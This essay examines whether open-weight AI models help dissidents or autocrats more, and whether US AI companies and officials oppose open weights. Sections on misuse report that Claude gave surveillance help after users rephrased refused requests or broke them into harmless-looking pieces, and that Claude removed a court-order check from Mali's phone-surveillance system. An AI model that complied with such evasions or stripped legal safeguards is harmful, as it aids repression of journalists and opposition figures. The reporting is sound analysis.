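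Of the three large models, only Meta's had downloadable weights when Lambert wrote on 17 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model runs on two Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each. A human-rights organization might buy those computers, and a lone activist could use the model through a sealed server if a host offered it.

American models have restrictions too. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training before releasing it, which may make it more likely to refuse an activist's questions about spyware. Its license also requires users to accept a policy on permitted uses. Meta can't see what someone does with a copy at home, so the policy probably matters more to organizations that publish apps than to individuals. DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 carry the MIT license, which lets people do almost anything with them.

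People who run models on a laptop give up fairly little by avoiding Chinese ones. Muse Glimmer beat Qwen 3.6 27B on the tool-use test, needs about the same amount of memory and has a permissive license. Alibaba has since released Qwen 3.8 and, in early December, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen 4, so the Chinese models may be ahead again. But a Tibetan group that wants a private assistant for letters, translations and a simple website can now get a decent one without using a Chinese model.

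## Whether open weights help autocrats as much as their opponents

The police who watch that Tibetan group can download the same assistant, and nobody can take it away from them either. Gladstein accepts that despots will keep using AI to improve their repression. In his July essay, he recalls that two years earlier AI had seemed "an inevitable upgrade for dictators and a downgrade for dissidents". He now thinks agents strengthen small groups far more than they strengthen states.

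### The argument from scarce labor

Gladstein doesn't set his argument out formally, but it has roughly four steps.

1. An agent mainly supplies labor, such as research, writing, translation, design and programming.
2. A state already pays people to do all of this, while a small opposition group has hardly anyone.
3. An organization gives its first workers the most valuable jobs, so each extra worker adds less than the one before.
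4. The same agent is therefore worth more to the group than to the state.

Suppose a group of three people gets agents that do the work of three more. The group's capacity doubles, while the same agents would add only a tenth of a percent to the capacity of a ministry of 3,000. But the ministry can probably afford a thousand times as many agents, which would double its capacity too. In that case, Gladstein's conclusion holds only if doubling capacity helps the ministry much less than it helps the group.

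For propaganda, autocrats seem to gain little from open weights. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a banned user linked to Chinese law enforcement who claimed that 300 people in his province worked on covert influence. His unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them got over 300 shares or comments. The state already had plenty of writers, and using agents to write another 50,000 posts wouldn't bring it more readers. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) similarly found no meaningful reach for two more campaigns that probably came from China.

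Evidence about hacking also partly supports Gladstein. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-backed hackers and individuals. The report covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026.

AI can strengthen a government's opponents without helping anyone's freedom, so the small groups that gain aren't always the ones Gladstein has in mind. In Bangladesh, one person with 29 Claude accounts produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories favoring a party that had lost power. People whom Anthropic linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had Claude read about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts and then impersonate him in conversations with his contacts.

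### Why surveillance may be different

A state that taps phones and films streets collects far more than its officials can review, so another reviewer remains useful no matter how many it already has. A human-rights group with a thousand AI agents has no national phone records for them to review. The third step of Gladstein's argument therefore looks much weaker for surveillance than for propaganda.

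*How Autocrats Weaponize AI* (Cevallos, 2025) made a broader version of this point in the Journal of Democracy more than a year before Gladstein's essays. Albert Cevallos helps run an AI program for activists at the Center for Applied Nonviolent Actions and Strategies (CANVAS). He writes that states will always have more money, data and computing power, as well as police and courts to act on what they learn. Activists also tend to get training and money for a new technology a year or more after it becomes widely available. An activist can download an open-weight model on the same day as a ministry, which shortens part of that delay, but she still needs someone to teach her to use it.

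Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, expect poorer governments to catch up as inference gets cheaper. They report that the average score on a measure of digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and they consider AI a big factor. But the measure also covers internet shutdowns and disinformation, so the rise doesn't show how much AI contributed.

The second step also has a problem, because a dictator's staff may be numerous but not very good. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, explains that rulers often choose loyal people over talented ones, since a capable general could also stage a coup. Even the loyal ones shirk, steal and leak. Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI could let a ruler replace some of his officials or watch them more closely, for example by flagging a change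 in someone's spending. AI agents would then give him competent staff who don't plot against him, which he had always lacked.

The possibility that autocrats could use AI to monitor the people who work for them should worry activists more than extra propaganda. Chenoweth's research suggests that movements win partly because the regime's own people stop obeying. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) warns that autocrats could use AI to root out officials who leak or quietly delay orders. In 2000, Serbian police pretended not to hear an order, which might have been harder if software had been checking whether they received it.

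### How governments have used AI

The table lists some documented cases. Anthropic reported those involving Claude, and OpenAI reported those involving ChatGPT, including one from *PRC-linked abuse* (2025). Cevallos describes the Moscow cameras, and *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), by the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law, describes the Chinese censorship.

| Who | What they used AI for | What kind of model |
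|---|---|---|
| A consultant for Mali's intelligence service | Building a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards and write files on their users | Closed (Claude) to write the software, unnamed local models to run it |
| A Chinese religious-affairs intelligence office | Files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan exiles, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Presbyterians | Closed (Claude) |
| Chinese city police and state security | Daily reports on dissidents at home and abroad | Closed (Claude) |
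| Chinese provincial "cyber special operations" | Monitoring and profiling critics, translation and propaganda | Open (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5), with closed ChatGPT to edit reports |
| A user claiming to work for a Chinese government client | Planning a tool to scan social media for political and religious content | Closed (ChatGPT) for the plans, unknown for the tool |
| Two Iranian security units | Surveillance software and analysis of opposition posts | Closed (Claude) |
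| People producing content for Russian state media | Articles and broadcast scripts | Closed (Claude) |
| An operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Running about 300 fake influencers and drafting testimony for the United Nations | Closed (Claude) |
| Moscow authorities, 2021 | Finding protesters by their faces | A specialized system, not a language model |
| Chinese authorities and internet companies | Censoring online content | Mostly home-made |

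Closed models may be prevalent in this table because their use is easier to detect, rather than because autocrats prefer them. OpenAI and Anthropic can see what their customers do, but outsiders generally can't see what a police force does with a model on its own computers. We know about the open models in the fourth row only because someone who used them also asked ChatGPT to polish his reports, and OpenAI couldn't confirm what he said about those models.

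The religious-affairs office is the best evidence against the idea that states gain little from AI because they already have the labor. Anthropic says the work once took many teams of analysts, but a single office with an AI assistant now produces thousands of investigations a month. Its files noted each target's scandals and anything else officials could use as leverage.

Another Chinese operation sorted ten private citizens into categories for "control", which could mean stopping them from filing a petition, summoning them for a coercive talk or watching their movements. A local security bureau also asked for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver and for details of screenings by the Oslo Freedom Forum, HRF's own event.

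The Iranian units used Claude partly to write code. One built a browser extension that looked like a tool for prayer times but collected people's identities from social networks. The other analyzed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts to monitor.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026). Lower costs could still lead governments to target more people. A police force that could once afford to investigate only a movement's leaders might now investigate everyone who came to a meeting.

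### What a ban achieves

Anthropic banned every account it tied to these operations, in one case before the work had done any apparent harm. In June 2026 it stopped someone who was using Claude to build a commercial system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The system was still a pilot. Anthropic linked the account to S2T, a surveillance company whose leaked brochure the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023.

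Other users were banned only after Claude had helped them. Claude refused to write one Chinese surveillance report, but gave usable guidance when the user rephrased the request. In another case it complied over many sessions. It refused nine out of ten of an Iranian hacker's openly malicious requests, so he broke the work into harmless-looking pieces, which it accepted more often.

A ban or refusal also doesn't stop people from going elsewhere. ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Japan's future prime minister in mid-October 2025, but the user returned by the end of the month with a report on how it was going. OpenAI noted that month that it increasingly found people using several companies' models at once. Klein told Axios that some users had moved to open models after Anthropic's safeguards or bans made Claude too much trouble.

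Mali is the clearest example of the limits of a provider's control. A single consultant, probably in Bamako, used Claude as the main engineer for a system called Lakana 360. It covers all three national mobile networks, identifies people by voice when they change SIM cards, and flags anyone who uses encryption or a VPN. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but Claude removed that check at the consultant's request from the part of the system that compiles a file on any phone number. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services abducting and detaining journalists and opposition figures.

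Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended Claude's work on the software. But the finished system uses a language model on the government's own machines, so it kept running. Anthropic doesn't name the model, but it is very likely open-weight, because Mali doesn't train its own language models and developers of closed models rarely hand over their weights.

A closed provider can slow an abusive government down, deny it the best model and tell the public what it was doing. No one can do any of this when a government runs a downloaded model. But Anthropic could expose these operations only because it could examine its users' conversations, which is why Gladstein doesn't want dissidents to use Claude.

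### Where AI fails an autocrat

AI doesn't necessarily give a regime what it wants, whichever kind of model it uses. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian focus on systems that predict who will cause trouble. The officials who run such a system have to decide how suspicious someone must look before it flags them. If they set the threshold low, they punish many harmless people and provoke anger, but if they set it high, they miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that better engineering can't remove it.

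Because plotters are so rare, even a fairly accurate system mostly flags innocent people. Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 10 million are planning an uprising. With a low bar for flagging people, the system catches 90% of the plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The police get a list of 900 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. With a higher bar, the system catches half the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The list then has 500 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people, but the other 500 plotters are free to continue.

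People also change their behavior once they know the government is watching. They wear masks, use code words and move to private chats. Local officials, whose careers depend on keeping things quiet, manipulate the numbers they send to Beijing. Anastasopoulos and Lian think the result is "threshold whiplash", in which the government tightens control, provokes a backlash and then suddenly loosens control. They cite China's zero-Covid policy, which Beijing largely abandoned on 7 December 2022 after protesters across the country held up blank sheets of paper.

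That example is better evidence that a government can misjudge public anger than that AI failed to predict it. Language models may also make the dilemma less severe. In the made-up case above, the police could have AI agents read the messages of all 100,000 innocent people and clear most of them before making any arrests, which used to take many analysts. The agents would make mistakes too, but a government could lower its threshold for flagging people without provoking as much anger.

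Repression can also leave AI with worse data, because people who are afraid stop writing what they think. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes the abstract of a paper on this problem, which its author calls the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". Using data on censorship in China, the author found that AI censored less accurately where there had been more repression, and that its accuracy dropped further during crises, when people revealed what they really thought. A downloaded language model might reduce this problem somewhat, because it has also learned from people who write more freely in other countries.

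A regime needs people to act on even an accurate warning. Lian (2026) points out in *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem* that the people a regime relies on to use force can shirk, defect or disobey. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will make any dictator invulnerable, but it is less reassuring for an individual activist, since arresting her may take only two obedient officers.

Researchers who have considered both sides tend to expect a mixed outcome. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) questions the assumption that AI favors autocracies. Molly Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship, told Truex in *Will AI create permanent dictatorships* that people once expected social media to be good only for democracy, but it ended up helping both organizers and repressive governments, depending on who used it better.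 Cevallos likewise calls the struggle "a contest of skills over conditions". None of them has measured whether autocrats or their opponents gain more from agents.

### What a regime would lose without open weights

Even if autocrats gain more from AI than their opponents do, whether open weights are to blame depends on what a regime would lose if nobody published them.

The Chinese government would lose very little without open weights. Alibaba and DeepSeek would still train models, and Chinese law would still require them to help the security services. The provincial police who said they had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 could have asked the companies for private copies. Amodei fears a model that China trains in secret for its army and security ministry, and that model's weights wouldn't be published. But Chinese dissidents would lose the models they can run privately.

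Iran has fewer options. Its security units had to use Claude from a country Anthropic doesn't serve, and Anthropic closed 16 of their accounts. Without open weights, they would have to keep opening disguised accounts, make do with weaker models of their own or ask a friendlier government for help. They would probably manage, but with more interruptions.

Mali would lose the most. It would keep the intercepted calls, the watch lists and the links to the national identity register, which don't need a language model, but it would need a new way to turn those records into readable files. If it used Claude for this, Anthropic could notice and cut it off. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that open release can spread dangerous abilities "beyond any single government's control", and Lakana 360 is a good example of that danger.

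A government like Mali's could still buy AI that it can't build itself. Dergacheva (2026), in *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance*, describes a growing trade in surveillance technology. A seller could install a language model on a customer's own servers without publishing the weights. But the customer would have to pay for the model and depend on the seller to improve it, whereas an open model is free and doesn't create that dependence.

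Ending open releases now would have a smaller effect, since nobody can recall the weights already public. Anthropic found that all of its surveillance cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more powerful Fable and Mythos. Governments can therefore do a lot of spying without the newest models, and the open models they already have may be good enough for years. Governments would miss later improvements, but so would activists, who have less money to buy a replacement and are in more danger if a provider reads their prompts.

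Ending open releases would therefore probably hurt China's dissidents much more than its police. In Mali the difference would be smaller, because the intelligence service and its critics both depend on models that others train.

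## Whether AI companies and officials are trying to stop open weights

In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein asks why "the top American AI companies and government officials" oppose open-weight models. He names no official and cites no bill or lobbying document when he makes this accusation.

A company could oppose open weights by speaking against them or lobbying for rules that would block them. Keeping its own weights private is different because it doesn't stop others from publishing theirs.

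### From Kimi K3 to the industry letter

The dispute became urgent in July 2026, after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. On 20 July, Axios reported that Trump administration officials wanted to make it harder for American companies to use Chinese models. According to a summary, *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), they were considering security warnings, limits on government purchases and other regulatory pressure instead of a complete ban. In 2025, the Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which restricts American business with listed companies.

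Four days later, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and 21 other companies and organizations published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Willison writes that Microsoft "shepherded". He thinks it was meant to discourage the government from banning or limiting open models, and he considers worry about such restrictions reasonable after the Fable 5 shutdown.

The signatories want the government to help startups and researchers get computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation as a widely used technique. They accept that some companies extract value from closed models unlawfully, but want narrow legal and commercial rules against that.

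Their letter is mostly about American business. They write about factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms, and never mention dissidents or dictatorships. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute comes closer to Gladstein's reasoning. In an article summarized by *Media Monitor*, she said the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power.

NVIDIA's copy of the letter lists the original 25 signatories. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August, so Gladstein's "more than 150" is correct but low. Microsoft hosts the longer list, which includes Amazon, SpaceX, Intel, Cisco, Uber, OpenClaw and Atomic Chat, the phone app that Gladstein mentions.

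Gladstein names only Microsoft, Meta and IBM as signatories of the letter. OpenAI and Google also signed, which is more surprising and considerably weakens his accusation. But signing required little of them, since the letter doesn't commit anyone to publish a model.

### What the companies have released

What companies publish is better evidence of their views than what they sign.

| Company | Signed the letter | Open-weight models |
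|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | gpt-oss, in two sizes |
| Google | Yes | The Gemma family |
| Amazon | Yes | Ergo |
| Meta | Yes | Llama, Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open |
| Microsoft | Yes | The Phi family and an edited DeepSeek R1 |
| NVIDIA | Yes | The Nemotron family and hundreds of others |
| SpaceX | Yes | Older versions of Grok |
| Anthropic | No | None |

OpenAI has the most mixed record. In March 2025, it told the White House that DeepSeek was state-controlled. It proposed that countries wanting full access to American chips ban Chinese models that violate users' privacy or create security risks. A spokesperson then said the company wasn't asking to restrict people who use models like DeepSeek. Even on this narrower reading of its proposal, OpenAI had asked governments to keep some Chinese models out of data centers.

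Five months later, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Before the release, its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still stayed below the level the company treats as high risk. OpenAI signed the letter in July 2026, despite Dean Ball's doubts about openness at the frontier. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI executives have been publicly skeptical of open-weight models.

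OpenAI has lobbied against some Chinese models and kept its own best models closed, but it has also published weights and asked Washington not to restrict them. This doesn't show that OpenAI is trying to stop open weights in general. A dissident who runs Qwen might not care much about the distinction, since a ban on Chinese models would remove many of her best options.

The accusation fits Google even less well. It has published Gemma models since 2024, including small ones that run on phones, while keeping Gemini closed. Google has made no known public call to restrict open weights. Google and Amazon have both invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, yet both signed the letter that Anthropic rejected. Both companies also rent out computers on which customers run open models, so they can make money from open or closed models.

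Axios thinks a company's business model helps predict its position, and NVIDIA's interest in selling chips fits that view. But OpenAI and Google signed even though cheap open models could take some of their customers. They may have believed what they signed, or thought it unwise not to sign when the White House favored open models.

### Anthropic and its critics

Anthropic is the only leading American developer that did not sign the letter. In the statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its claims that open weights widen access, help competition and give customers more control. He also agreed that narrow rules were the right way to deal with distillation. He disagreed mainly with the letter's claims about safeguards and defense.

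His denial that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban seems accurate, as no such proposal has turned up. But the company has asked for rules that could limit some open releases. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that it has backed state AI laws and proposed a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they can carry passengers. An AI regulator that worked the same way could stop a company from publishing a model that failed its tests.

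In October 2025, long before Kimi K3, White House AI adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture is when companies get the government to write rules that protect them from competitors. Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, had made a more general version of this argument in a 2023 talk, warning that regulation benefits established companies and that AI companies were already asking for it.

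Anthropic has money at stake. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, and it was preparing to go public that summer. Axios notes that if open models win, AI could become more like a commodity, which would reduce Anthropic's and OpenAI's profits.

However, Amodei argued in July against banning Chinese models, which are among Claude's cheapest competitors. Officials were already considering how to discourage American businesses from using them, and he could have supported a ban on national security grounds, as others did. His opposition suggests that protecting sales is not Anthropic's main aim.

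That is good evidence against the simplest version of Sacks' charge, but not every version. A company can sincerely believe in a rule that also helps its business, and Anthropic can afford safety tests more easily than a startup can. NVIDIA also profits from its support for open weights. Since both sides have something to gain, it is more useful to ask what Anthropic's rules would do.

### Whether mandatory testing would block open releases

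In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. Critics objected that developers couldn't shut down copies on other people's computers. Lawmakers limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls, but developers would still have had to take reasonable care that modified versions didn't cause a disaster. Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI, Google and Meta spoke against it. The governor vetoed the bill.

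Gladstein could argue that a serious test would measure what a model can do after someone removes its safeguards, because with open weights someone will. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimates that removing them from GLM-5.3 costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, and GLM-5.3 is about as good at building exploits, so a regulator who agreed with Anthropic could hardly approve GLM-5.3. Because the US government can't make Z.ai submit to a test, an American rule might stop only American companies from publishing such models.

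Amodei's supporters can point to gpt-oss, which OpenAI published after testing it roughly as a strict regulator would. Amodei's exemption for weaker models would probably cover most models that fit on an activist's laptop today. Transformer describes a tiered approach in which evaluators would judge whether a developer can safely release a model with a given level of ability under current conditions. The developer of a model judged unsafe could release it later, once defenders had caught up, instead of facing a permanent ban.

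The European Union's AI Act already takes a position between these. It excuses freely licensed open models from some paperwork unless they pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training uses more than a certain amount of computation. Developers of models that pose systemic risk have to test them and reduce the risks, whether or not the weights are open. The rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have kept publishing large open models. This is only mildly reassuring, because the European Commission couldn't fine anyone under these rules until August 2026.

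The state laws that Anthropic has supported since SB 1047 are milder. California's SB 53, which the company endorsed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but doesn't forbid them to release weights.

So mandatory testing would probably block only some of the strongest open models, at least at first. But small models keep improving. If laptop models stay about nine months behind the best closed ones, one of them could match Mythos Preview sometime in 2027. A threshold that exempted activists' models in 2026 might then cover them, unless regulators raised it as defenses improved. Gladstein would have good reason to ask Amodei where the threshold should be and who could change it.

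### Chips and distillation

Anthropic's two other proposals could make good open models rarer, though neither would forbid anyone to publish weights. Stricter chip controls would slow the training of Chinese models, including the ones dissidents download. Just Security observes that Chinese companies have kept releasing increasingly capable models despite existing controls, and that models are far harder to contain than physical supply chains.

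Amodei would accept slower progress on Chinese open models to keep China's army and police from getting better AI. Gladstein also fears those police, so he might accept it too, particularly if American companies published enough open models to make up for the slowdown.

Distillation is a harder case because it is one way developers make small models capable. A broad legal ban could worsen the laptop models that activists need, though nobody in this dispute is openly asking for such a ban. Both Amodei and the signatories want targeted rules, and a developer could still distill one open model into another.

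Anthropic can make distillation harder without a new law. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes measures that Anthropic announced in October after reporting large-scale attempts to copy Claude. One of them, "preserved thinking", stops customers from editing the history of a conversation, because such edits would help them extract the model's reasoning. Critics quoted by Axios think Anthropic is in an awkward position to object to copying, because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Protecting Claude may slow down some makers of open models, but it doesn't stop them from building their own.

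### What the Trump administration did

The administration's stated policy favored open-weight AI before the letter appeared. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan called for the government to encourage open-source and open-weight AI. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order under which companies could voluntarily give the government early access to powerful models for testing. The order could have become a new obstacle to open releases.

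The White House left open models out of its AI testing plan, which officials described to leading AI companies on 4 August. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that the plan covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also report the exemption. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese news site Guancha (2026), officials told the companies that Chinese open models wouldn't need testing either.

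The result was nearly the opposite of what Gladstein alleges. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google faced a government review before they could comfortably release their best models, while Meta or NVIDIA could publish weights without one. Bloomberg described the exemption as a setback for Amodei.

Open models might later lose the exemption and have to undergo review if their abilities improved sharply, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which draws on American press reports. The White House didn't plan to publish the framework, so outsiders can't check what would trigger a review.

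Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested an independent AI regulator modeled on the American securities industry's self-regulatory body. Guancha reports that companies would have a large say in safety reviews. Activists should watch this idea closely, because closed developers could help write tests that open models are bound to fail. The letter's many signatories would presumably want a say too.

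Officials did little to help open models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in Las Vegas that the government meant to support the American open-source AI ecosystem. But Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, points out that the White House left open-weight AI off the list of 15 technologies it named in August as critical to national security. The omission looks more like neglect than opposition.

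According to Zhou, the government hadn't added any Chinese open-model developers to the Entity List over distillation by mid-October. On 24 November, a White House official told Reuters that the administration's "clear and long-standing policy has been strong support" for open-weight models. AsiaOne, which carried the story, lists only a few examples of that support, mainly favorable remarks and the exemption from testing.

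### The campaign against Chinese models

Officials are much less friendly to open models from China. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of stealing American labs' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". In July, Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese AI companies if it found that they had stolen it through distillation.

By November the Treasury and Kratsios' office were discussing a milder measure. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a plan to make American companies reveal on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, would have to disclose that Alibaba's Qwen powers its customer-service agent. Reuters couldn't tell whether the plan was gaining support.

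A disclosure rule is meant to discourage companies from using Qwen, though it wouldn't prevent anyone from downloading it. It could also help customers such as activists, who might reasonably want to know which model a service uses before trusting it with a membership list, especially if they work on Tibet or Hong Kong.

Congress has considered stricter measures. In June 2025, John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, and the committee's senior Democrat introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which MeriTalk reports would have barred federal agencies from using AI from companies like DeepSeek without special approval. In April 2026, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, chair of the Homeland Security Committee, began investigating American companies that use Chinese open models. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security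 Risks* (2026) lists their concerns as national security, cybersecurity and the economy.

Their report came out on 20 November. They compare Chinese models to the telecommunications equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. They also mention break-ins at several large South Korean banks in the autumn. According to press accounts, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

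The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing, because a phone network needs its supplier for parts and updates, while a company can keep running a downloaded model without its maker's help. But the chairs are right that replacing a model could take months if a company had built many products around it.

Garbarino and Moolenaar oppose China's lead in open weights, but not the practice of publishing them. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes the 12 recommendations in their report. The first group is about building an American alternative, and they want American developers of open models to get more computing power. They also want the government to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and to establish an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

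On 2 December, Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance had appealed to lawmakers, citing lower AI costs across many industries. The group still saw a need to lobby, even though the White House said it supported open weights.

### Whether a ban would work

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on whom the government tries to control.

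A ban on use by federal agencies is the easiest, because the government decides what it buys, but it would still need to know which models it already has. Reuters reported in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations. Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on a version of Kimi, so an agency that bought a similar tool might not realize it contained Chinese weights.

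Adding a lab to the Entity List would probably do less than supporters hope. The article relaying Axios' July report describes a listing as a way to block American access to a lab's technology, but the list mainly restricts what Americans send to a company, and export rules generally don't cover material that anyone can already get freely. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has been on the list since January 2025, and Hugging Face still ran its GLM-5.2 in July 2026 to investigate the break-in.

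Congress could go further and forbid Americans to download Chinese models. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a ban on importing Chinese AI technology, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. The bill didn't pass. It would have been very hard to enforce against individuals, since people can share a small model on a memory card. Even so, HRF's American trainers could hardly have taught activists to use Qwen while risking prison.

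The government would have more success targeting the places where people get models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes this point about export controls, arguing that they can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Hugging Face is an American company, as are the largest cloud providers. An order to stop hosting Chinese models would remove models that account for about two-fifths of Hugging Face's downloads. It would also affect people abroad, even if Congress intended to restrict only American businesses. An activist in Bangkok, for example, might have to use Alibaba's ModelScope instead.

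The US government could most easily restrict open weights by ordering American companies not to publish new ones, because it could act before any copies existed. Courts might strike down such an order, since a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. But judges might decide differently about weights, which are numbers that a machine produces rather than text that a programmer writes. No official has publicly proposed such a general order, and it would contradict the policy the White House announced in November.

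### Whom the accusation fits

NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon publish open models and have asked the government not to restrict them prematurely. OpenAI has also done both, though its 2025 proposal gives Gladstein some reason for distrust. The claim under the essay's title, that the top AI companies are "trying to stop" a revolution that would empower the public, therefore misdescribes the industry.

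Anthropic comes closest to what Gladstein describes. It publishes no weights for Claude, warns about powerful open models and wants a testing system that could keep the most dangerous ones private. It appears to oppose the unrestricted release of the strongest weights, but not open-weight models altogether, since it supports weaker ones and opposes a ban.

The accusation against officials needs a similar correction. The Trump administration favors American open models and has treated them more lightly than closed ones, but it is trying to discourage the use of Chinese open models. The two House chairs want to exclude those Chinese models from government work. None of the measures under discussion in November would have made it illegal for a foreign activist to run Qwen at home.

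She could still be harmed if these measures became a broader campaign, because many of the models she can run are Chinese. She would then need good replacements, which depend on how much American companies publish. Nearly all of them have signed a letter praising open weights, but OpenAI and Google still don't release the weights of their best models.
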